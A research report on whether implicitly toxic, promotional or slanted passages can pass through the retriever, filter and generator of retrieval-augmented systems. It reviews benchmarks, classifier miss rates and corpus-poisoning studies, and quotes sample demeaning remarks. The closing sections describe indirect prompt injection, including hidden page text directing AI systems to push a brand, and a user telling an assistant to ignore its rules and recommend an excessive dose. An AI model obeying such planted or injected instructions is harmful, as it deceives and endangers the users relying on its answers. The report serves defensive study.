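# Implicit toxicity in retrieved content: can harmful text pass the retriever, filter and generator of a retrieval-augmented system?

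## How a retrieval-augmented system answers, and the claim in dispute

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages in a collection of documents and places them in a language model's prompt, and the model uses them to answer a question. The collection, or corpus, may be a company's private files or the open web. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which joined a trained text generator, whose knowledge is fixed in its parameters, to a searchable store of text. Replacing the store with a newer one updated the answers the system could give. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity now have retrieval built in.

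The replaceable store is also a weakness, because anyone who can change it can change the answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 135 works, treats this as the central problem of the field, since an attacker doesn't need to touch the model or the user's prompt. One concern is harmful text that looks harmless. A passage might demean a group of people, advertise a product or tell only part of a story, all in polite words, and pass from the corpus into an answer.

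### One question through the pipeline

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software cuts each document into chunks. OpenAI's guide to its retrieval service gives a default of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chunk, with an overlap of 400 between neighbours, so nearly every sentence in a long file appears in two chunks. A neural network called an embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The vectors go into a database.

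Now a user asks, to take the guide's own example, when we went to the moon. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector **q**, and the retriever compares it with the vector **d** of each stored chunk, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so the result depends only on the angle between them. The result is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for any two vectors at right angles.

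The guide scores three sentences this way. One that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 gets 0.65, one that names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon gets 0.43, and one about eating a moon cake gets 0.28. Counting shared words would have ranked the moon cake sentence first, with 40% overlap, and the sentence with the right date last, with none. Word matching still helps with exact terms, so the standard method described by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs both kinds of search and merges the rankings. OpenAI's file-search tool also runs both, then reorders the results before the model writes.

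The retriever returns the best few chunks. A filter may then remove some of them. For example, a score cutoff of 0.4 would remove the moon cake chunk. Other filters use a language model to drop or compress passages. The remaining text goes into a single prompt with the question and an instruction. In one of OpenAI's code samples, the instruction is to answer "using only the provided sources". The generator then outputs the answer, July 1969.

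Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, a benchmark of attacks on Chinese-language RAG systems, write these steps as a composition of functions. Let q now stand for the question itself, i for the instruction and C for the corpus. The retriever R returns k passages, the filter F selects or compresses them into m passages, with m no larger than k, and the generator G produces the response r:

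R(q, C) = (c₁, …, cₖ)

F(q, R(q, C)) = (c′₁, …, c′ₘ)

r = G(i, q, F(q, R(q, C))) = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ c′₁ ⊕ … ⊕ c′ₘ)

The sign ⊕ means joining texts end to end. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, give nearly the same model without F; a system with no filter passes everything it retrieves to the generator. G receives passages from C only through R and F, so a harmful passage has no effect until someone asks a question close enough to retrieve it. An attacker who adds a set of passages A changes only C, which becomes C ∪ A. Liang and colleagues also run trials in which they insert A later, among the retrieved or filtered passages, so the planted text skips R, or both R and F.

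None of the three functions uses harm as a criterion. R scores relevance, and almost any kind of content can be relevant. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) mixed 520 harmful passages into Wikipedia text and sent harmful requests to six retrievers. The most successful retriever ranked the matching passage first for 61% of the requests. Retrievers that did well on ordinary trivia questions also tended to do well on harmful requests, and two that were built on safety-trained language models showed little benefit from that training. The experiment shows that a similarity score does not account for harm, but because the requests asked for harmful text, it does not estimate how often such text would turn up for an innocent question.

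The filter, F, selects passages that are useful for answering the question. Liang and colleagues say that filters often remove planted refusals (texts meant to make a system decline to answer) because a refusal does not help answer the question. This criterion gives no reason to remove a passage that does help, whatever else it contains. An operator can add a toxicity classifier at this point to detect harmful text, but the basic design does not include one.

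G is meant to give an answer faithful to its context. SafeRAG's prompt instructs the model to answer solely from the retrieved documents, much as OpenAI's sample does. The model behind G has usually had safety training as well, so G is the stage of the standard pipeline most likely to resist harmful text. Faithfulness and safety can conflict. When BehnamGhader and colleagues put retrieved harmful passages into the prompts of three chat models, all three gave more harmful responses than without them, though again to users who had asked for harm.

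### Who can write to the corpus

Arzanipour and colleagues allow both public and private documents in their corpus. The public ones come from Wikipedia, Reddit and other websites, and the private ones include a hospital's patient records and staff notes. Almost anybody can contribute to the public sources by publishing a web page, changing existing text on a wiki or commenting on a forum.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how much user-written material these systems read. They gave 176 questions in 11 topic groups to three open deep-research agents, programs that run many web searches and write a report from the results. User-written pages made up 17–23% of the addresses the agents retrieved. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, such pages received 12.1% of the citations. The same few pages also appeared repeatedly.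 One agent retrieved a single YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Editing a page like that can therefore affect answers to quite different questions from different people.

A curated private store is harder to get into, and Zhang and colleagues object that papers on RAG poisoning usually assume write access, which they think is often unrealistic for such stores. That seems right for outsiders, but a private corpus can have many authors. Employees write notes, customers send in complaints, and vendors supply the manuals and product sheets from which a support assistant answers. A vendor has legitimate access and a commercial motive, so it can promote its products covertly without breaking in. Little research on defences addresses what enters the corpus. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of 64 papers on attacks start with malicious content in the corpus,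 while only 4 of 56 papers on defences start by controlling or tracing what the corpus holds.

Harmful text can also be in a corpus without any attacker. Zhang and colleagues recall that Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce after surfacing an 11-year-old Reddit joke, whose writer was surely not targeting an AI search product. In corpus poisoning, by contrast, somebody deliberately adds or alters documents so that a system retrieves them and changes its answers. A poisoner can choose the topic, page and wording to suit the retriever. An old sneer or a slanted article was not written with the retriever in mind, so whether it is retrieved depends on chance and on how much similar text exists.

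Liang and colleagues describe the toxic text on the internet as the work of attackers, which somewhat blurs the difference between text planted to poison a system and toxic text that was already there. The difference affects what an experiment can establish, because a poisoning trial measures what a determined person can achieve, not how often ordinary users encounter existing toxic text. It also affects remedies, since a check on recent edits might catch planted text but would do nothing about a page that has stood unchanged for a decade.

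### The claim and its five premises

Liang and colleagues write that earlier research on toxicity attacks concentrated on direct prompt injection, in which a user types instructions meant to make a model depart from its intended behaviour. They found no dedicated study of toxicity in RAG. A user who asks a poisoned RAG system an ordinary question about the moon may be the victim rather than the attacker, as in direct injection. Their benchmark therefore includes toxicity, particularly implicit toxicity, which is harmful meaning expressed without overtly offensive words. They write that such an attack "can easily bypass the retriever, filter, and generator".

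In the abstract of the conference version, published in July 2025, Liang and colleagues claim that attacks of every kind bypass retrievers, filters "or" advanced language models. On that wording, a toxic passage counts as a success if it gets past the retriever, even if the generator then leaves it out. The stronger wording requires the passage to get past all three, which it must do to reach the reader.

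Liang and colleagues concede that advanced generators are already good at detecting and avoiding both explicit and implicit toxicity, and list bias, discrimination, metaphor and sarcasm among the things they detect. They make an exception for soft ads, which they use in their toxicity trials. A soft ad is a promotion worked into a factual passage so that it reads as part of the facts.

Suppose somebody adds a passage to the moon corpus that gives the correct date of the landing and also implies, without using any rude words, that some group of people contributed nothing to the landing. The strong form of the claim holds for this passage only if five premises are true when a user asks the question.

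1. **The retriever returns the passage.** It has to rank among the top k for a question that people really ask, in competition with the genuine passages on the subject.
2. **The passage survives filtering.** The insinuation has to survive too. A compressor that keeps the date and cuts the aside has let the passage through and stopped the harm.
3. **The generator carries its content into the answer.** An answer that gives only the date does not qualify, even if it cites the poisoned page. An answer that quotes the insinuation in order to reject it is a borderline case, and a study has to settle in advance how to count it.
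4. **The answer is harmful and goes unnoticed.** There are two conditions in this premise. The text must do some harm, to the reader or to the people it describes, and neither an automatic check on the output nor the reader must recognise it for what it is.
5. **The harm is due to the planted passage.** The same system, given the same question without that passage, would not have produced it. This needs a comparison run, because An et al. (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that even a safe model with safe documents can generate unsafe text.

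For harmful text that was already in the corpus, the fifth premise applies with "planted" struck out.

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, so the probability that all five hold for a given question is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4)

If every factor were 0.8, the product would be about 0.33. The claim that harmful text passes "easily" therefore requires a high probability at every step, or an attacker with enough attempts to make up for a low one. In their study of planted promotion, Zhang and colleagues similarly express the probability that a report mentions the promoted name as the probability that the search returns the altered page, times the probability of a mention if it does. They record citations of the page separately, because an agent can cite the page without mentioning the name. A study that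 pastes the passage into the generator's prompt estimates only the later factors, so its result is an upper bound on the rate when the passage must first be retrieved.

### What an attack success rate counts

Most experiments in this area report an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that were judged successful. The judge may be a person, a language model or a few lines of code that search for a string. Formally it is a function J that assigns 1 or 0 to each response, and for n trials

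ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

The goal is to measure how often responses meet the real criterion of success, and J is a stand-in for that criterion, often a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The rule is precise, but a rate computed from it would have no bearing on safety.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), an influential study of false answers, planted five passages per target question in databases of up to millions of texts. It counts an attack as successful when the attacker's chosen answer appears as a string in the output, and it reports that human evaluation gave similar success rates. Liang and colleagues adopt this measure but search for attack keywords, which in the toxicity trials are the words of the advertisement. They report the attack failure rate, which is 1 minus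 the attack success rate (ASR), so a higher number means a safer system. A string match is evidence for the third premise, but it cannot show whether the matched words hurt or deceived anyone.

How a study counts attempts matters as much as its choice of judge. An attack that works on one attempt in ten has an ASR of 10% if each attempt counts separately. If the study instead counts a success when any of ten independent attempts works, the same attack has an ASR of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Xu and colleagues add that papers in this field differ in their targets, what the attacker may know and how much text the attacker may plant, so headline rates from different papers cannot be ranked against one another.

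## What implicit toxicity is and why classifiers miss it

An operator who wants to keep harmful passages out of answers will probably try a toxicity classifier, which is software that scores text for harm. These classifiers were developed around online comments, and the usual definition of toxicity reflects that. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, cites a common definition in which a toxic comment is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech is narrower, because it attacks or discriminates against people for belonging to a group, such as a race or religion. An insult to a referee can be toxic without being hate speech. Most research on implicit toxicity is in practice about hate speech.

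Explicit toxicity is harmful language that a reader can recognise from the words, such as slurs, insults and threats, while implicit toxicity is harmful language without such words. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), a paper on explaining covertly misogynistic posts, similarly describes explicit abuse as "unambiguous in its potential to be abusive", while implicit abuse requires the reader to infer something that the text does not state. The distinction does not depend on how harmful the meaning is, and a courteous argument that some group deserves fewer rights may do more damage than a swear word. Jin, Qi and colleagues (2025) note in *MDIT-Bench*, a benchmark of toxic content in images and text, that implicitly toxic language may even be positive in sentiment.

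### How inoffensive words carry the meaning

A euphemism replaces a harsh phrase with a mild one. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) quotes a chatbot's nostalgic reply about a time when "people knew their place", a gentle way to describe a society that denied some people equal rights. A sarcastic speaker says the opposite of what they mean. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", which praises a woman's courage in order to mock her body or clothes.

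Metaphors and similes attach the qualities of one thing to another. A post in *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian hate speech dataset, compares certain politicians to loyal dogs wagging their tails for the United States. In Iran, calling someone a dog implies servitude and low status, so the comparison is harsher for a Persian reader than for an English one. A rhetorical question makes a claim while appearing to ask for information. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, quote "Women already have the right to vote, so why are you fighting for it?" The question implies that women have nothing left to complain about.

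Some implicit toxicity depends almost entirely on background knowledge that the writer and reader share. Gajewska and colleagues discuss a text whose writer wants America to return to how things were in the South before. The text doesn't mention race, so a reader has to know about slavery and the segregation laws that followed it to see what the writer wants back. In *ParsHate*, cultural and historical references of this sort account for 48% of the implicit hate, compared with 36% for sarcasm and figurative language.

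Wang and colleagues sort implicit hate by what a judge needs to recognise it. Some sentences require only a careful reading, others require knowing a fact about the event or group they allude to, and a third group requires knowing the situation in which they were said. The remark about the brave woman belongs in the third group, because a friend could say the same words sincerely to someone about to skydive.

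### Four hard cases

Implicitly toxic text has a harmful meaning that its words do not show. Either part of this definition can be hard to apply.

A history article might quote a slur to show how newspapers of the period wrote. The word is offensive, but the article reports it and does not use it against anyone. A test that looked only at words would label the article explicitly toxic. Classifiers do make this mistake. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, analysed 540,000 hand-labelled tweets and found that classifiers confused quoting or mentioning hate with expressing it. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services also flagged replies to hate speech and slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed. The history article is not toxic, so "recognisable from its words" has to mean words that the writer uses in earnest.

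A harder case is the polite defence of child labour in an example from Wen and colleagues. A user suggests that it was awesome for children to help out in the factories of the Industrial Revolution. GPT-3.5 replies that some people take a negative view, but that the children learned valuable skills and nobody was forcing them. The reply insults no one, but it is harmful because it excuses serious mistreatment, partly with a falsehood. An economic historian writing soberly about the wages that working children brought home might use much of the same vocabulary, and reasonable people could disagree about where to draw the line. The user's question also matters. Wen and colleagues have a category for replies that go along with something toxic in the question, and these made up 22% of GPT-3.5's implicitly toxic replies. A passage in a corpus, however, isn't paired with a particular question until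 somebody retrieves it.

Suppose a passage on the moon landing gives the correct date and adds that serious stargazers choose one company's telescopes. This is an opinion if the writer believes it and has no stake in the company, but a hidden advertisement if the company secretly paid for it. The harm then comes from the concealment and from what readers buy as a result. The sentence is the same in both cases, so no classifier that receives only the text can tell them apart. SafeRAG's soft ads are hidden advertisements of this kind, though they would not count as toxic in hate-speech research because they demean nobody.

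A true statistic can also mislead. Wang and colleagues label as hateful the remark "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in." Even if crime there really did rise by 10%, the remark is still an insinuation about the newcomers, and a reader who knows the stereotype will recognize it. But a passage could report the 10% rise in neutral language and leave out that crime rose by 10% across the whole city. Such a passage names no group, and a fact-checker who tests each sentence separately will find nothing false.

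The word "toxicity" therefore covers three different things in the debate about RAG: demeaning meaning, covert promotion and slanted selection. A judge who knows the society a text comes from can recognise demeaning meaning from the text alone. To recognise covert promotion, the judge needs to know who wrote the passage and why, or at least notice that it mentions a product the subject does not call for. To recognise slanted selection, the judge needs to know which facts the writer omitted. One sentence can do more than one of these, as the remark about the crime rate does. Nearly all the measurements below concern demeaning meaning, and they do not estimate how often a classifier would miss covert promotion.

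### How a classifier arrives at a score

To train a standard classifier, developers start with texts that people have labelled as toxic (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0). A small language model, such as the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa, turns each text into a vector **h**. A final layer multiplies **h** by a vector of weights **w**, adds a constant b and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1:

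p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + b))

Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce the average, over all the labelled texts, of the loss

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A toxic text that scores 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one that scores 0.03 adds about 3.5. After training, someone has to choose a threshold above which the software treats a text as toxic. The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested return scores for several categories of harm and let the customer set the threshold. A lower threshold catches more toxic text but also flags more harmless text. Perspective API, Google's scoring service, gave the defence of child labour a score of 3%, so the text would pass at any threshold a customer is likely to choose.

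Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, which it can do without understanding the text. If 95 of every 100 toxic training texts contain an offensive word and few harmless ones do, weights that respond to those words reduce the loss quickly. The five politely worded toxic texts add little to the average loss. Data collection has made this reliance on keywords worse. The posts in Offensive Twitter, an early dataset, came from searches for offensive keywords, which guarantees that keywords predict the label.

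Names of groups become cues in the same way, since people who attack a group tend to mention it. When Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's text moderation service 400 short texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385. A cue like this does little to help detect implicit hate. *RAGing Against Misogyny* cites evidence that mentions of named entities can improve detection of explicit hate but worsen detection of implicit hate.

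The system that Wang and colleagues built to solve this problem still makes both kinds of mistake. It flagged a Chinese comment as hateful when the swearing in it expressed admiration for a gamer's skill. It failed to flag a remark that a woman had risen so fast that she must know how to communicate with male bosses. Wang and colleagues attribute the second mistake to positive workplace words such as "promoted".

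Newer systems often use a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether text is safe. *Opir* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, traces the approach to Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on examples from six categories of harm. The model receives a written policy along with the text and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. An operator can also give a policy to a general-purpose language model and use that model as a judge without fine-tuning it.

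Larger models are trained on more history and idiom than small classifiers, and they can write out their reasoning before classifying a text. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives the example "He's one of those people", where a reasoning step leads the model to work out who "those people" are. But the policy also limits what these models flag. If it has no category for hidden advertising, a model that follows it correctly will label a hidden advertisement safe.

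### The 2023 experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model could write toxic text that the classifiers of the time would miss. They took 311 questions from BAD, a dataset in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke chatbots into toxic replies, and told GPT-3.5 to give toxic answers without using toxic words. Three annotators, all university students of English, labelled 56.91% of the answers toxic, which left about 180 for the test.

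The attack success rate (ASR) in this study is a miss rate, the share of toxic texts that a classifier labelled non-toxic. It doesn't measure any effect on readers. Wen and colleagues tested Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation tool, two RoBERTa classifiers they fine-tuned on the ToxiGen and BAD datasets, and Davinci003, an OpenAI language model they prompted to act as a judge.

For comparison, they ran the same classifiers on two older datasets, ToxiGen and Latent Hatred. ToxiGen contains about 274,000 short machine-written texts about minority groups. Half are toxic and half benign, and more than 98% of the toxic ones are implicit. Latent Hatred consists of posts from hate groups on Twitter. Crowdworkers picked out the implicitly hateful posts, and trained annotators then sorted those by type, such as stereotyping or incitement.

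| Toxic texts from | Perspective API | OpenAI moderation | ToxiGen classifier | BAD classifier | Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive Twitter (explicit) | 14.10% | 73.20% | 14.40% | 1.90% | 6.20% |
| ToxiGen | 72.28% | 67.93% | 33.97% | 20.92% | 9.24% |
| Latent Hatred | 72.92% | 74.64% | 42.14% | 16.09% | 11.37% |
| BAD | 76.77% | 82.11% | 55.28% | 24.85% | 26.25% |
| GPT-3.5 replies | 96.69% | 96.69% | 75.14% | 64.09% | 58.47% |

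*Miss rates reported by Wen and colleagues; lower is better.*

Every classifier did worst on the replies from GPT-3.5. Even the best, Davinci003, missed 58.47% of them, give or take about 7 points for a sample of this size. Wen and colleagues call existing classifiers' performance on the older datasets impressive, which is fair for Davinci003 and the BAD classifier on ToxiGen and Latent Hatred. Perspective, however, missed nearly three-quarters of the toxic texts in both datasets and almost all of the toxic GPT-3.5 replies.

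Classifiers can also miss explicit toxicity. OpenAI's tool missed 73.20% of the posts in Offensive Twitter, which the compilers had found by their offensive words. Its miss rate on Latent Hatred was about the same. A likely reason is that the tool and the dataset define toxicity differently. Much offensive language doesn't attack a protected group, so a tool built to enforce rules against hate and threats may be following its own policy correctly when it lets profanity through. A detector's miss rate therefore depends on whether the people who labelled the test data were looking for the same thing as the people who built the detector.

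Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about RAG. GPT-3.5 wrote its replies to avoid offensive words, so they resemble text a careful attacker would plant more than the sneers and slanted articles already on the web. Latent Hatred, which real people wrote for other people, probably represents that existing text better. The study also gives no false-alarm rates, and without them a classifier that labeled everything toxic would look perfect.

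A small model can recognise implicitly toxic text once it is trained on enough examples. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the BAD data plus 4,000 toxic replies written by language models and labelled by people. The new classifier caught 82.32% of the toxic GPT-3.5 replies, while the older ToxiGen, BAD and Davinci003 classifiers caught between 24.86% and 41.53%. It also did slightly better than the old BAD classifier on the BAD data.

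However, it had trained on replies from the same source as the test. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on Latent Hatred, then tested them on that dataset and three others. They were right about 80–82% of the time on Latent Hatred but only 57–72% of the time on the others. A filter retrained on older insinuations may therefore do much worse on new ones.

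### Detection since then

Commercial services had not improved much by 2024, when Hartmann and colleagues audited them. Perspective missed 75.4% of the toxic texts in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. On Civil Comments, a set of longer and more explicit comments, it missed 20.9% of the toxic texts. Amazon's service missed 51.9% on ToxiGen and 8.1% on Civil Comments.

Perspective's scores were more informative than its toxic or harmless labels. Given one toxic and one harmless text from ToxiGen, it scored the toxic one higher about 83% of the time. Many implicitly toxic texts therefore scored above harmless ones but below the threshold for being labelled toxic. A customer could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but would also flag more harmless texts.

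Fine-tuned language models can show an even wider gap between explicit and implicit hate. *ParsHate* reports F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of hateful texts that a detector catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct) on a scale of 0 to 100. A fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 84 on explicit Persian hate but 5 or lower on every type of implicit hate. Its lowest score was 2, on cultural and historical references.

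Most published results for guard models concern harmful text in general. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5% of harmful model responses, WildGuard 72.3% and Roblox Guard 86.3%. Those tests include plenty of overt harm, so the figures probably overstate how much implicit toxicity the models would catch. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) tested one kind of implicit toxicity, Chinese sentences whose toxic meaning depends on harmless-looking new slang. The accuracy of Llama Guard 3 and another specialised safety model fell substantially on these sentences. A model cannot recognise an insult coined after its training unless it can look the word up.

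General-purpose models do better, and how much better depends on the prompt. Gajewska and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 ToxiGen texts for each of six groups. When asked for an immediate verdict, the model caught 42.2% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. When asked to reason first, it caught 59.3% and wrongly flagged 4.5%. They then built a system in which a moderator model could consult other models that had been given Wikipedia articles about the group discussed. This system caught about 75% and wrongly flagged 3.1%.

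Adding facts about each group improved results, which suggests that missing background knowledge causes many of the misses. Without a reasoning step, the model caught 75% of the hateful texts about Black people but 22% of those about Asian people. Even the full system missed a comment saying that most of the people serving and cleaning at cinemas are Asian, which reads as a plain observation.

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 57.8% of toxic ToxiGen texts, whereas Davinci003, a much weaker model, missed only 9.24% in the 2023 results. This gap probably reflects the studies' different samples and prompts rather than a decline in models' reading ability. A prompt that makes a model flag text more readily will lower its miss rate but raise its false-alarm rate. Without a false-alarm rate for Davinci003, we cannot tell which model was the better detector.

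A recent small model comes close to human labels on hate in general. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge machine-written text and found a recall of 91.8% and a precision of 81.7%. Most of the errors were harmless texts that the model called hateful. But when Tonneau and colleagues tested the larger GPT-5.1 on a representative sample of tweets, in which hate is rare, it reached high recall only with very low precision.

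Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. All the models in these tests also have stronger successors, so the miss rates are better read as results from 2023 to early 2026 than as the best that classifiers can do.

SafeRAG concedes that advanced generators are good at detecting metaphor, sarcasm and discrimination. This seems to overstate their ability somewhat, since *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors. But a generator can leave out an insinuation without recognising it. For example, if the user asked when something happened, the generator may omit the insinuation because it doesn't answer the question.

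### One million passages

The false-alarm rate matters more than it seems to because toxic passages are rare in most collections. Suppose that a corpus holds 1 million passages and that 0.05% of them, or 500, are implicitly toxic. The true share will vary by corpus. For comparison, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets on the day they studied were hateful, whether explicitly or implicitly.

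Let the filter be Gemini 2.5 Flash with a reasoning step, at the rates that Gajewska and colleagues measured. It catches 59.3% of the 500 toxic passages, which is about 296, and misses about 204. It also flags 4.5% of the 999,500 harmless passages, which is about 45,000. In general, if π is the share of toxic passages, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged passages that are really toxic is

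πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Only about 0.65% of flagged passages, or one in 150, would be correctly flagged. If the base rate were 0.29%, the share of hateful tweets, instead of 0.05%, the figure would still be under 4%. The same calculation applies to the other detectors.

| Detector, at its ToxiGen rates | Recall | False-alarm rate | Toxic passages missed, of 500 | Harmless passages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
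| Perspective API | 24.6% | 1.2% | 377 | about 12,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, immediate verdict | 42.2% | 2.3% | 289 | about 23,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning first | 59.3% | 4.5% | 204 | about 45,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, consulting other models | 75.0% | 3.1% | 125 | about 31,000 |

*Rates from Hartmann and colleagues for Perspective and from Gajewska and colleagues for Gemini; the passage counts follow from them.*

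At a recall of 59.3%, half of the filter's flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 3,400 harmless passages. Its measured rate is one in 22.

The real losses would probably be smaller than the table suggests, and less evenly spread. The harmless texts in ToxiGen are about minority groups, the subject on which classifiers raise the most false alarms. Text on unrelated subjects, such as a dishwasher manual, would rarely trigger one. Many of the lost passages would be about the history, health and rights of minorities, so the people the filter should protect would find less information on subjects that concern them.

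An operator can instead filter only the few passages retrieved for each question. This takes less compute, but the filter still makes errors. If its false-alarm rate is 4.5% and its errors are independent, the chance that it removes at least one of five harmless passages is 1 − 0.955⁵, or about 21%.

Using the scores to decide which passages people read first is more promising. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets ranked in the top 3.2% of scores. If that held for the corpus, reviewers would find about 250 of the 500 toxic passages by reading 32,000. At the study's assumed rate of 100 tweets an hour, this would take 320 hours, and more for passages longer than a tweet. A company could do that once for a private store of documents, but nobody could do it for the open web.

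### Posts and replies are not passages

Toxicity researchers have mostly measured social media posts and language model replies. In both cases, the classifier receives the whole text, more or less as a reader would. In a RAG system, indexing software cuts a passage from a longer document, the passage has to rank well for a question, and a generator then rewrites it. The datasets described above don't test any of these steps.

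The simplest difference is length. ToxiGen texts average about 100 characters, while a chunk of 800 tokens runs to several paragraphs, perhaps with a single demeaning clause. The harmless sentences might dilute the score. Hartmann and colleagues offer some evidence against this, since all five services seemed to do better on the longer texts of Civil Comments, but those comments average only 48 words and are mostly explicit.

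Splitting a document into chunks can change what a passage means. If a chunk begins just after the sentence that identifies "they", neither a classifier nor a reader can determine who is being accused in the remark about the neighbourhood's crime rate. The history article can look toxic when it isn't, if one chunk contains the slur and the adjacent chunk contains the explanation that the writer is quoting. Overlap between chunks makes both problems less likely but doesn't rule them out.

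Paraphrase probably weakens some kinds of implicit toxicity more than others. Sarcasm depends on exact wording and tone, so a generator that reports that people called the woman's outfit brave removes most or all of the mockery. An insinuation that depends on which facts the writer chose can survive complete rewording, because the generator may keep those facts and cannot restore the ones the passage left out.

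## Planted content compared with planted instructions

A toxic insinuation does harm only when it reaches a person. In many well-known attacks on language models, by contrast, the attacker plants a command, the model follows it, and the user sees only the result. Protection against planted commands mostly won't stop toxic passages, although an operator might expect it to because a web page can carry either kind of text.

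### One question in four forms

Suppose someone asks a health assistant whether a herbal sleep tablet works. An attacker could interfere with the answer in four ways.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types, for example, an instruction telling the assistant to ignore its rules and recommend a dose far above the one on the label. The documents in the corpus may all be sound.

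In indirect prompt injection, the user asks an ordinary question, and the attacker puts an instruction into something the model will read to answer it. A page about the tablet might contain a line, hidden from human visitors, that directs AI systems to recommend one brand. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the model receiving its rules, the question and the outside text as one sequence. Developers can mark where each part begins, but the model can still obey an instruction in the outside text.

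In corpus poisoning with false facts, the page falsely states that a regulator has approved the tablet as a treatment for insomnia, but it contains no instruction. A generator that relies on the page gives a wrong answer, which anybody can disprove by checking the regulator's register.

When an attacker poisons a corpus with harmful content, everything a planted page states about a sleeping tablet may be correct. The harm could come from an aside implying that women who complain of sleeplessness mostly want attention, a brand name inserted among the facts, or a summary that covers the one trial in which the tablet helped and omits three in which it didn't.

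| Attack | Who writes the text | Does it address the model? | What the user asks | What a defender can look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Yes | For something the operator's rules forbid | Commands in the user's message that conflict with those rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | Anyone who can edit something the model reads | Yes | An ordinary question | Commands in retrieved text, or actions the user didn't request |
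| Poisoning with false facts | Anyone who can write to the corpus | No | An ordinary question, often one the attacker chose in advance | Conflict with other sources, or one odd answer recurring across documents |
| Poisoning with harmful content | Anyone who can write to the corpus | No | An ordinary question | A demeaning meaning, a hidden motive or a missing fact |

The two kinds of poisoning overlap. An invented crime statistic about a minority is both false and demeaning, and a fact-checker could catch it solely because it is false. Terminology also varies. For instance, Wang and colleagues class commands planted in a RAG database separately as supply-chain injection, which counts as indirect injection in this report.

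The attacks also differ in what a success rate measures. A planted instruction can succeed without harming anyone, as when a model obeys a command to use a certain word. For each of its 9,697 cases of direct and retrieved injection, the medical benchmark *MPIB* (2026) therefore records both whether the attack worked and how severe the clinical harm was, on a scale from 0 to 4. Only outcomes of 3 or more count towards its rate of clinical harm. A toxic passage contains no command, so a study has to measure the harm itself or use a proxy.

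### Searching for a false answer

A defender can sometimes find false facts without knowing the truth, because an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer often plants several documents that agree on it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, built a detector that relies on this agreement. For each token in a retrieved document, with vector xᵢ, it computes

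Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

where x is the document, y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:" and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to xᵢ. The result is large if a small change to that token would strongly affect how likely the model is to produce the phrase. The detector collects the most influential words, keeps those that recur in several of the five retrieved documents, and repeats the test with each surviving word as the predicted answer.

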